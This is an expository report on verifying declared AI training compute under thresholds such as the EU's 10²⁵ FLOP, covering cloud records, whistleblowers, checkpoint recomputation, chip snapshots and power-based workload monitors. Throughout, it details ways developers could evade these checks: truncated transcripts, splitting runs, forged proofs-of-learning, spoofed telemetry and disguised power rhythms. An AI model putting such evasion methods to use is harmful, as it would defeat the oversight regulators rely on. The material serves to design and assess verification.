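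An error rate of 5% would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company hosts 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are reportable training runs. The classifier would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs, but also about 50 of the other jobs, so most of its alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that customers declare what they are running and that the cloud company investigate when the classifier disagrees or is unsure. The company would report a customer to the regulator only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect honest customers' privacy, but it would rely heavily on the cloud company's judgement about a client it wants to keep.

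### A declaration just below the threshold

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model for 30 days on rented H100s at one site, using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 10% below the EU threshold. The site's electricity meter recorded 15.3 gigawatt-hours over those 30 days, which is an average of about 21 megawatts. If each H100 needs 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the reading fits 16,384 chips. At 40% utilisation, they would have performed:

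16,384 chips × 2.592 × 10⁶ seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This estimate is well above the threshold and 1.9 times the declared figure. But some honest estimates differ by a factor of two, and each assumption here is uncertain. The usual utilisation range of 20% to 60% would put the total between 8.4 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer's figure would be right if the chips had run at 21% utilisation, which would be poor for an experienced team but not impossible.

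The chips may also have done work that the developer doesn't have to count, such as calculations repeated to save memory, which the European guidelines exclude. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an operator declares 10²⁵ FLOP for a run in which such repetition raised the chips' total to 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the 40% describes everything the chips computed, and the developer's run repeated the same proportion of its work, the countable total falls to 1.1 × 10²⁵. If a fifth of the chip-hours also went to serving customers, the total falls further, to 9 × 10²⁴, which is what the developer reported.

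So the meter reading justifies an inquiry but not a fine. Benchmark results are too coarse to settle the matter. The difference in the accounts would be less than $6 million at the price given above, and a developer could plausibly have spent that on other computing. Billing records would at least show how many chips the developer rented, but low utilisation could still explain the discrepancy.

The regulator could settle the question with the cloud company's log of which chips worked on the run and measurements of how many operations they performed. Traffic between servers would help identify those chips, because chips that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job. If the records showed 10,000 chips running at 35% of peak speed for the whole period, the total would be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the regulator could close the case. If they showed all 16,384 chips running at 40%,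 the run would exceed the threshold even after the allowance for repeated work, and the regulator could reject the report without seeing the model or its training data.

### When outside records aren't enough

This solution works only if the cloud company is independent of the developer. Google and Meta run their own data centres, and other developers have close financial ties to the companies that host them. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress in AI. They recommend spot checks on cloud companies and possibly licensing them. If the developer in the example owned the site, it would hold the deciding log itself. The regulator could still get energy readings from the utility and invoices from the chip seller, but neither would show how much of the site's computing was for the run.

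Developers can also divide a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a part. Heim and colleagues argue that a threshold just above the current frontier discourages this, because a next-generation model would need so much compute that its developer would have to involve more than ten companies. This argument doesn't apply to the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is now well below the largest runs. If two cloud companies each hosted half of the 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP run, both would see less than the threshold amount.

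Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic about catching divided runs. In their scheme, cloud companies would verify who their customers are and report large jobs to a central body, using identifiers in place of names if necessary. The central body could then add up the parts of a divided run. Warning signs would include linked customers whose jobs follow one another closely and regular transfers of data between jobs at different companies. The scheme aims to make evasion slow enough to be unattractive. Seferis and Fist would consider it effectively safe if a developer needed three years or more to train a frontier model undetected, because the frontier would have moved on by then.

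Their conclusion rests on several assumptions, including that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier run. That assumption is reasonable for the largest models, but 5,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months, and many more companies can supply that many. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) identifies another weakness. Pooling reports works only if each cloud company can recognise training on its own chips, so a customer that successfully disguised each part of the run would defeat the scheme. One sign of disguise would be an expensive cluster that does its supposed job unusually slowly.

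Splitting a training run across data centres isn't suspicious in itself, because developers struggle to find enough electricity for a huge cluster in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that several AI companies already train models this way. If one cloud company owns all the sites, it can fairly easily add up the compute used at each. A regulator should therefore worry more about whether anyone has records for all the sites than about how many there are.

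About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, which limits the records a European regulator can obtain. The Commission can demand information from any developer that sells its model in the EU, but getting records from a foreign cloud company would require help from another government or an attempt to enforce European law abroad. As an interim measure, Erben and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to ask their cloud companies for usage data as proof of compliance. This could help an honest developer in a borderline case, but a dishonest one could submit records from one cloud company and leave out another. The regulator would still need a way to check that the records were complete.

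### What whistleblowers add

Records from several organisations can agree and still be false if the organisations cooperate. In the example, this would require someone to change the log of the run and the measurements from the chips, and someone at the cloud company to go along with it. Each additional false record probably means another person who knows about the deception and could report it.

Employees can also supply information that invoices and meters don't contain. An engineer may know that the company ran a second training job under another name, or that managers told the team to choose whichever assumptions kept the total below 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and colleagues suggest a whistleblower scheme specifically for developers that own or are closely tied to their cloud company, where independent records are scarcest. Erben and colleagues propose protecting staff at both developers and cloud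 companies.

Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive (2019/1937) to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues say a good programme would offer secure channels for anonymous reports, and confidentiality and protection from retaliation for people who give their names. They leave open whether the existing directive is enough for AI companies. The directive may give little practical protection to an engineer in California, where dismissals fall mainly under American law.

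A tip doesn't prove a violation either, since an employee may misunderstand a project or have a grudge. It is most useful when it helps the regulator decide which records to demand. If an engineer said that all 16,384 chips had worked on the declared run, the regulator could demand the utilisation log for those 30 days instead of a year of general accounts. A lack of tips is much weaker evidence, since a company that broke the rules may have kept the knowledge to a few loyal people or made everyone else afraid to speak.

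## Recomputing parts of a declared training run

A verifier can check a training run directly by repeating part of its computation, in addition to using circumstantial evidence such as invoices, meter readings and tips. Training is a series of small updates to the model's parameters, and the training program computes each update from the current parameters and the next batch of data. If a developer saves the parameters at intervals, a verifier can start from one saved copy, run the training program on the data that the developer says came next, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy.

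### Repeating a segment

Developers already save such copies, called checkpoints, so that they can resume training after a crash. A training transcript consists of the checkpoints, the data in the order the model processed it, and the code and settings. It contains what a verifier needs to count the compute, including the model's size and the number of tokens. The declared run in the earlier example used 10,000 chips for 60 days. If the developer saved a checkpoint every hour, the run would divide into 1,440 segments of about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP each. A verifier who repeats a segment can measure its operations without guessing the utilisation.

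In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, the scientist must commit to a record of the run before the verifier chooses which segments to check. The scientist records each segment's starting checkpoint, batches of data and final parameters, then combines the hashes of these records in a Merkle tree, which fixes many files with a single hash and lets the scientist later reveal one without the others. The verifier then draws segments at random, using a number that didn't exist when the scientist committed, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. The verifier repeats those segments and measures how far each result lies from the recorded one, relative to how far the parameters moved during the segment.

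A checkpoint must contain more than the parameters. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also saves the optimiser's running averages of past updates, the state of the random-number generator, and the run's position in the data and in its schedule. Without these, recomputing an honest segment can give a different result. At 12 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameter and its two running averages, one checkpoint of Llama's 405 billion parameters takes about 5 terabytes, and 1,440 checkpoints take about 7,000. *SciCheck* saves space by drawing the segments to recompute after each pass through the data, so that the scientist can delete the other checkpoints. In a run that goes through its data only once, the developer and verifier would have to draw segments more often, perhaps daily.

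### How many segments to check

If a developer has falsified a share f of the segments, one random check misses the falsification with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching it is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified segment, a verifier needs to check 29 segments if the developer falsified 10% of them and 299 if it falsified 1%. These numbers don't depend on the length of the run. In the example, repeating 29 one-hour segments would take 290,000 chip-hours, or 2% of the original run, and repeating 299 would take 21%. If the developer saved a checkpoint every six minutes, 299 checks would take only 2%, but it would have to store ten times as many checkpoints.

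The formula treats the checks as independent, but a verifier wouldn't normally check the same segment twice, so the exact probability is slightly higher. Xia and colleagues calculate that 10 checks among 200 steps have a 5% chance of catching at least one false step if one step is false, 23% if five are and 41% if ten are. The simpler formula gives 40% for ten false steps.

A larger error comes from assuming that every check of a false segment exposes it. If checks expose only half of the false segments they test, the verifier needs 59 checks instead of 29 in the 10% case. The formula also fails if the developer can predict which segments will be drawn or change its records afterwards, so the developer has to commit to its records before the draw.

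Even when all of this holds, random checks are unlikely to find a single false segment. For example, a developer might join the records of two different runs, so that only the segment at the join is false. With 1,440 segments, 29 checks would find the join 2% of the time and 299 would find it 21% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend tests that use little enough compute for a verifier to apply them to every segment.

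A verifier could also concentrate its checks on segments that look odd. Xia and colleagues rank the steps by sudden changes in the model's error and by the size of its updates, then take most of their sample from the top of the list. In tests with a model of 7 billion parameters, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps with a falsified learning rate, the setting that controls the size of updates, but only 1 of 15 steps where the developer had skipped the update. On a smaller model, guided audits for falsified learning rates took 49% and 67% less time than random ones. When the skipped updates didn't stand out, the guided audit took 38% longer than a random one. The researchers also set the sample sizes using their knowledge of where the false steps were, which a real verifier wouldn't have. Since the developer records the measurements and could smooth them, a verifier should keep a substantial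 part of the sample random.

### Why omitted work is harder to catch

Some developers have reasons to overstate how much training they did. A contractor might skip updates to save money, or a company might exaggerate the amount of safety data it used. Either would then have to invent checkpoints, and an invented checkpoint usually won't match the result when a verifier reruns the segment that supposedly produced it.

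A compute threshold gives developers a reason to under-report, which they can do using only genuine records. Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to report 9 × 10²⁴, just below the European threshold. It could hand over the records of the last 45% of the run and present the first checkpoint among them as the start of training. The verifier could recompute every segment and find no discrepancy. A model's parameters normally begin as random numbers, so the verifier must also establish that this run began that way. If the model already predicts text well at its supposed start, it has had earlier training.

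The verifier must also find out whether another model supplied the training data. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed repeating segments of a training run to prove that someone had done the work of training a model, and it listed a version of this problem as a threat. Someone with a copy of a model could use distillation to train a close imitation and obtain a valid record for it, without having any record of training the original.

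Repeating the imitation's training can't reveal this, because training on a sentence takes the same number of operations whoever wrote it. The evidence has to come from information about the data, such as each document's source and date, purchase records, and logs of the jobs that generated any synthetic text. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring every model that performs large-scale inference to have a declared training history. A developer would then break the rule by generating large amounts of data with an undeclared model on monitored chips, but it could still buy the data from someone whose chips nobody monitors.

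### Shavit's snapshots from the chips

A developer that omits a whole run provides no transcript to check. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that starts from the chips and requires the developer to explain what they did:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip briefly stops its work and copies the part of the model in its memory. It hashes this copy and stores the hash where the developer can't alter it, or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The developer keeps the copy.
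2. The developer reports these hashes to the verifier, along with a hashed training transcript for each run that produced them.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of chip owners. They check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering.
4. The developer loads the actual transcript into a computing cluster that both sides trust and that can't send data out. The cluster checks the hashes, repeats the segment that led to the snapshot, and compares the result with the copy from the chip.
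5. Programs on the same cluster check whether the run obeyed the rule, for example by counting its total compute.

The snapshots have to come at random moments because a developer who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one. If a snapshot doesn't match any transcript, the developer may have carried out an undeclared run.

The formula for segments also works for chips, where f is the share of the developer's chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip recorded a snapshot. In the earlier example, the developer had another 10,000 chips, which may have trained a second model during the 60 days. If they did, and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, nearly all of those 10,000 would have recorded at least one, so f is about a half. Inspecting five of the developer's chips at random would then expose the second run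 97% of the time.

Smaller runs on larger stocks of chips take many more inspections to detect. Shavit calculated how many a verifier would need each year for a 90% chance of detection within 30 days.

| Compute limit | Inspections a year, 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

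These figures are for catching a run that reaches twice the limit. A snapshot from the first half of that run would show only permitted training, since the developer could have stopped there. A regulator who wants to catch runs at 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has to calculate with half that amount, which doubles the number of inspections.

Shavit also considered whether a developer could avoid detection by changing the number of chips. Training for longer on fewer chips lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors get more opportunities to find each chip. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection.

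Even worldwide, inspections wouldn't take an unreasonable number of inspectors. Under the same assumptions, covering the 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted in early 2026, with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, would take about 115,000 chip inspections a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would need about 115 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

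Making the logs trustworthy is harder. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features, and a state with unlimited physical access could probably defeat these features where they exist. Shavit relies on inspectors to notice the resulting damage. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and he knew of no simple way for firmware to detect training, so some chips would have to be exempt. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that logging model weights on chips was one to five years away.

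The scheme also works only if the developer can't produce a false transcript that leads to the same snapshot. Shavit called this problem "proof of training transcript" and left it unsolved. He considered it harder than the problem in *Proof-of-Learning*, where a cheater wants to avoid the computation of training. A developer hiding a forbidden run already has the true transcript and might be willing to use twice the original compute to make a false one.

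### Proof of training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) studied a narrower version of this problem, in which the verifier wants to know what data produced a model. Their method combines two low-compute tests with rerunning suspicious segments of training.

The first test checks the starting point of training. The developer hashes every item in its dataset, combines the hashes with a short number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed. Public procedures turn this seed into the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. The verifier can repeat these steps and compare the results. A developer that presented a half-trained model as a fresh start would fail, because the model's parameters wouldn't match the ones from the seed. Changing even one bit of the data would change the whole order, so the developer also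 can't easily design false data that steers the model to a chosen result.

The second test uses a model's short-term memory of its training data. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it unusually well compared with similar text it hasn't been trained on, and this advantage then fades. For each segment, the verifier tests nearby checkpoints on a small sample of the declared data. The advantage should peak at the checkpoint immediately after the model was supposedly trained on that data.

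Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints. They also found the effect in published checkpoints from the Pythia family, with up to a billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. When they sampled 1% of the data, the new tests used 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any repeated segments.

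The tests worked well at detecting data that the developer claimed but hadn't used. The researchers left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data, and the memory test distinguished even the 5% omission from honest training. When they joined two different runs, the parameters jumped at the join, and the model after the join showed no memory of the earlier data. Filling the gap with artificial checkpoints removed the jump, but those checkpoints showed no sign of having learned the declared data.

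Undeclared data was harder to find. When the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind to a segment, or 5% more in the form of computer code, the memory test did not detect the addition, because a verifier can't test for data it doesn't know about. But the additions moved the parameters further than usual, and repeating the segment confirmed that something was wrong. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments could go undetected.

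This gap matters more when checking for copyrighted data or hidden behaviour than when checking a compute total. To hide half of a run's compute, a developer would have to add a great deal of data to many segments, and random checks would probably include at least one of them. But the developer might make the added data's effect less visible by secretly lowering the learning rate, a possibility the researchers left to later work.

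### Different chips, different numbers

Repeating a segment is not simple, because the same program does not always give the same result. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) identifies three causes of such differences between types of GPU. The GPUs may handle number formats differently, they divide parallel work differently among their processing units, and their memory caches affect which pieces of work finish first. The differences can grow over many updates, so two models trained from the same transcript can end up with similar average accuracy but quite different answers to individual questions.

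*Proof-of-Learning* dealt with this by accepting a repeated segment if the distance between the two sets of parameters was below a threshold. The threshold has to be large enough to allow for rounding errors in honest runs, which gives a forger the same margin. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described forged proofs that, in most of its tests, reproduced more closely and took less work to make than the proofs it compared them with. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented attacks that it said were guaranteed to succeed against the proposed check. It also explained that a better threshold was hard to find because nobody had a precise model of how hardware noise affects training, so nobody could prove how much margin a forger needs.

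*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that a successful forgery would make a model appear both to have been trained on certain data and not to have been. A compute regulator would have the same problem if a model had two plausible training histories with different compute totals. Choi and colleagues say their methods defeat all the attacks published by 2023, mainly by fixing the starting parameters and the data order, but they don't claim to have proved that no other attacks exist.

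### OVIG's narrower tolerance

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make forgery harder. It compares gradients, the numbers that determine how an update changes each parameter. Before the audit, someone repeats honest training on several types of chip and records the differences between the gradients, from smallest to largest. The permitted limits are three times these values. In an audit, a committee repeats random intervals of the run and rejects any interval whose differences exceed the limits at any point in the range.

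The researchers calibrated these limits on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They then tested four ways of departing from the declared training: skipping part of a batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating with fewer bits and altering the data. OVIG rejected every affected interval. In a more demanding test, a dishonest trainer knew the limits and tried to change a model's answers to chosen questions while staying within them. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 86% of the time without verification and never under OVIG.

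In the same experiment, a simple distance threshold became weaker as the repeated interval got longer. For Qwen3-4B, a threshold like the one in *Proof-of-Learning* stopped every attack when the verifier repeated a single step. With intervals of 400 steps, 31% of the attacks succeeded, and with 2,000 steps all of them did. The researchers' version of the memory test let through 86% of the attacks. That comparison is a little unfair to Choi and colleagues, who acknowledged that their tests couldn't catch small changes to the parameters and proposed repeating suspicious segments as well. The experiment also measured hidden behaviour, which takes very little compute to add.

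OVIG rarely rejected honest work, but its false-rejection rate depends on how its limits are calibrated. When Su and colleagues applied limits calibrated on one dataset to another, OVIG wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of intervals. At that rate, a verifier making 29 independent checks would have a 27% chance of rejecting at least one honest interval. After a failed check, the interval should therefore be repeated again on other hardware before anyone accuses the developer of lying.

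In its recommended setting, OVIG checks 5% of intervals and relies on a financial deposit to discourage cheating in the rest. If a trainer falsifies one interval, the chance of detection is 5%. Under the paper's formula, with its assumed false-rejection rate of 0.5%, the required deposit rises by about $21 for each dollar a cheat would gain from an undetected violation. A deposit of that size may be affordable for a small fine-tuning contract. But a company that expected a secret model to be worth $1 billion would have to deposit about $21 billion, and a state might value the model for reasons no deposit could offset.

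### Getting exactly the same result

A verifier wouldn't need a tolerance if both sides could reproduce every rounding error. *Verde* (2025) makes this possible by fixing the order of operations, so that different chips give identical results. This added 200% or 300% to the running time in some small cases, and the method worked only for programs on a single GPU.

Researchers have since made considerable progress. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how several generations of Nvidia GPUs round and order the calculations in a matrix multiplication, and reproduced the results exactly on an ordinary processor. Their method puts no extra burden on the developer, but matrix multiplication is only part of a training step. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) controlled the order of calculations across a whole cluster, so anyone can repeat any step of their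 run on a single piece of ordinary hardware and get the same bits. They also published the data, code and every checkpoint, which a commercial developer would be unlikely to do.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) address the undeclared data that Choi and colleagues found hard to detect. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the parameters before and after every update. Each update's starting fingerprint must match the previous update's final one, which makes it hard to insert an undeclared update between them. The software also reruns a random 1% of updates, so a developer that falsified 299 updates would have a 95% chance of being caught, by the same calculation as before. In tests with amounts of added text that researchers consider enough to corrupt a model, the software detected the text almost every time, while a statistical method based on Choi and colleagues'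 work often missed it.

However, the recording software runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter a protected part of it. That assumption seems reasonable for their purpose, a public leaderboard of research models, but it would be a weak basis for an agreement between rival states.

### How far this is from a frontier run

The experiments are small by the standards of the models that compute rules are meant to cover.

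| Work | Model and type of training | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 124 million parameters, pre-training | 1.3% of training compute, before repeating any segments |
| Xia and colleagues | 7 billion parameters in a full audit and up to 14 billion in repetition tests, fine-tuning | No overall percentage |
| Su and colleagues | 4 billion parameters, about 25 million of them trained in the cost test | 14.3% more computation |
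| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters, pre-training on two GPUs | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |

Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run took roughly 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the parameter method. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took almost six million times as much. The 14-billion-parameter tests come closer in model size, but they used a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, so the checkpoints are much smaller than those of a full training run.

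Some overhead may matter less at scale. Liu and Sharma's software added the least overhead when the GPUs spent much of their time waiting for each other, because it could run during the pauses. But a verifier of a frontier run would also need enough trusted chips to hold the model, and would have to reproduce the communication among thousands of chips and the restarts after failures. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit, which doesn't establish that months of pre-training can be repeated the same way.

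In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data during the run, so the developer can't commit to the data and its order beforehand. A verifier could still repeat individual updates using the model's recorded attempts, and perhaps regenerate the attempts too. But the defence against forged data in the scheme by Choi and colleagues wouldn't apply, which is a serious gap because a growing share of compute goes to reinforcement learning.

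Developers can start keeping evidence before these problems are solved. Shavit suggested that companies publish hashes of the transcripts of their large runs and practise checking each other's. A company that did this today would have to pay for storage but would reveal very little, and a verifier with better methods could examine the same records years later.

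## Measuring what a known data centre is running

Recomputation can test the training runs that a developer declares, but not the developer's claims about what its other chips were doing. In the earlier example, a developer with 20,000 chips declared a 60-day training run on half of them. Suppose it says the other 10,000 were answering customers' questions. A verifier who knows about the site can measure those chips as they run and check whether they behave like chips doing that work.

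### How training differs from other work

Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. When it runs on many chips, they repeatedly calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second, with power dropping by around 30% while the chips communicate. A service that generates text for customers has no such regular cycle, because requests join and leave the queue all the time.

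Idle chips are the easiest to recognise. An A100 draws roughly 60 to 100 watts when idle and about 370 watts when fully busy.

These differences are fairly easy to detect when nobody is hiding anything. It is harder to get a measurement that the developer can't falsify, and the four main sources of evidence differ a lot in how easy they are to falsify.

| Evidence | What it can show | How a developer could mislead the verifier | What the verifier needs |
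|---|---|---|---|
| Software telemetry | Each chip's load, memory use, temperature and power | Report false readings, if it controls the machine's software | A protected way of reading the chip |
| Timing and memory tests | Whether a chip has spare capacity | Have other hardware answer the test | Strict time limits and a test of every chip at once |
| External electrical sensors | The rhythm and amount of power use | Reshape the work or smooth the power supply | Sealed sensors and access to the site |
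| Network taps | All data that enters or leaves | Hide messages in permitted traffic or use another route | Control of every connection to the site |

### Readings from the chips

Nvidia's chips already have counters for load, memory use, power and temperature, and software can read them without slowing the workload. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The classifier they built from the readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. When training was disguised in ways the classifier hadn't seen before, accuracy averaged 95.2%. It fell to between 43% and 87% when the disguises were designed by someone who knew how the classifier worked.

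Training spread over several GPUs was harder to disguise, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, but the largest machines in the study had only eight.

Telemetry is most useful to a cloud company monitoring its customers, because a customer controls its own programs but not the underlying system that reads the counters. A developer that owns the data centre controls both. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that it could invent the readings, or replay some from permitted work while a hidden job runs. A better classifier wouldn't help, because its input would be false.

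### Tests that the chip has to answer in time

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's own readings. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle that includes a fresh random number, so nobody can solve it in advance, and times the answer. A chip that is busy with other work should answer late. They propose four tests, each aimed at a different part of the chip:

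- a search for an input whose hash falls below a target, which occupies many processing units and can also fill much of the memory
- a multiplication of large matrices, which uses the same circuits as most AI work
- a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the last, so that adding more chips doesn't shorten it
- a memory test that measures how quickly the chip can read and hash data, which shows whether the data is in its own fast memory or somewhere slower.

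These tests are well suited to checking a claim that chips are idle. If a developer says that 10,000 chips are switched on but unused, the verifier can have all of them do demanding work at once. The tests are much less useful for telling training from inference, since either workload would delay the answer. They also use power and take up capacity that the developer could sell.

A developer might use spare chips elsewhere to answer instead. Strict time limits make this harder, but chips in a nearby building could still respond in time. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as indications of use, not as proof against a determined adversary.

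### A sensor on the power cable

An external sensor avoids the problem of false readings because the verifier owns it. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, an Nvidia chip newer than the H100. They recorded the current for five seconds at a time, at ten million readings a second, while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data.

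The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power use at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters. The dip occurs because memory speed limits the update more than arithmetic does. Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of making training look like inference, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each method after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the methods, but only 48% to 88%, depending on the model, for the fourth, which mixed a light form of fine-tuning with inference. A separate rule based on the dip raised this to at least 98%.

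A classifier needs examples of forbidden work, and may fail on a kind that was not among them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded the current while GPUs ran the work that the developer had declared. He then built a monitor that raises an alarm when the current looks different, so it needs no examples of training runs.

Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200. The declared work, which served as the reference, consisted of reading customers' prompts, generating answers and idling. The monitor compared the current with this reference in overlapping five-second windows and started an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson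 hid among inference on the test day. The shortest lasted about five seconds. An alarm was already active when 47 of the episodes began. Among the episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3 seconds.

This is a strong result, but it covers one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises didn't adapt to the monitor. The hidden run that looked most like declared work also scored only just above the alarm threshold.

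An alarm means that the work was undeclared, not that it was training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during ordinary scientific-style computing that hadn't been declared. A developer would therefore have to declare everything its chips do, and inspectors would have to record each kind of work, with the recording spread over several days. In a small additional test, a monitor whose reference came from about four minutes of inference flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

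The approach depends on an accurate reference. If inspectors forget to record a type of declared work, the mistake is usually obvious. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. But if the developer secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor will treat training as normal and raise no alarm when it happens later. This failure is hard to notice, because the monitor still appears to work well on declared work.

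Even a small amount of training can have this effect. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of a separate recording of declared work would exceed it. If training makes up about 5% of that recording, the threshold rises to the level of the training and the monitor misses the best-hidden run. Inspectors would have to control what the chip does while they record it, then test the monitor with training they run themselves. The test has to resemble the hidden work that worries the verifier, because a monitor that missed the best-hidden run still caught more than 99% of undisguised training.

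Kimpson also tried the classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published. One flagged all his legitimate prompt-reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed a training run that shared the chip with inference. A classifier built in a laboratory may therefore not work on somebody else's workloads, even on the same type of chip.

### Ten thousand sensors

On the test day, Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, or one every three seconds, which is too many for inspectors to investigate individually.

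The estimate is also very uncertain because it rests on a single alarm, which came while the chip was idle. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. It ran declared inference for only about 28 minutes, with no false alarms. A sample that short is statistically compatible with up to 6.3 false alarms an hour, or 63,000 an hour across 10,000 busy chips.

A real system would pool the signals across chips. Suppose false alarms last ten seconds and affect chips independently. At the observed rate, about three of the 10,000 chips would be giving a false alarm at any moment. If the verifier investigated only when at least 50 chips raised alarms at once, false alarms would almost never trigger an investigation, but a hidden run on 1,000 chips would still be obvious.

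But false alarms may not be independent, because a software update or a sudden change in demand could make thousands of chips behave differently from their reference at once. Kimpson didn't test several chips together, so nobody knows how much pooling would help in practice. Pooling would also do little against a developer that trains on only a few dozen chips, although a run of that size would take years to reach the thresholds in current laws.

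### One meter for the whole site

A single meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install and guard than thousands of probes. Total power use alone doesn't show what the computers are doing, but a meter that takes frequent readings could detect the repeating pattern in power use from a large training run.

In their study of data-centre power, Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed a program to follow this rhythm. It divides the power readings into short overlapping periods, finds the frequencies that stand out in each, and looks for one that drifts slowly from period to period. Searching for a fixed frequency fails because real training speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested. Training produces a slowly drifting frequency, while inference produces mostly scattered noise.

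In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When each reading was averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32%, because the reading covered a whole cycle and the high and low phases cancelled out.

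A false-alarm rate of 1% for every five minutes still means about three false alarms a day at each site. To reduce this, Kimpson and colleagues convert each five-minute score into a multiplier and raise the alarm only when the running product passes 1,000. A score that only 1% of honest periods reach multiplies the product by 5, while a typical honest score multiplies it by about 0.7. Five such high scores in a row would set off the alarm, but typical scores would soon cancel the effect of a single one. The multipliers average one over honest periods, so if the periods are independent, the chance that an honest site ever sets off the alarm is at most 1 in 1,000. Simulating 2,000 days of honest work produced three false alarms.

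They also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only one, making the training steps extremely uneven, had much effect. The most successful version hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of those runs within a day. Most of the remaining runs would have gone undetected however long the verifier watched. With this disguise, a small test model needed 93% more computation to learn as much as it did with regular steps.

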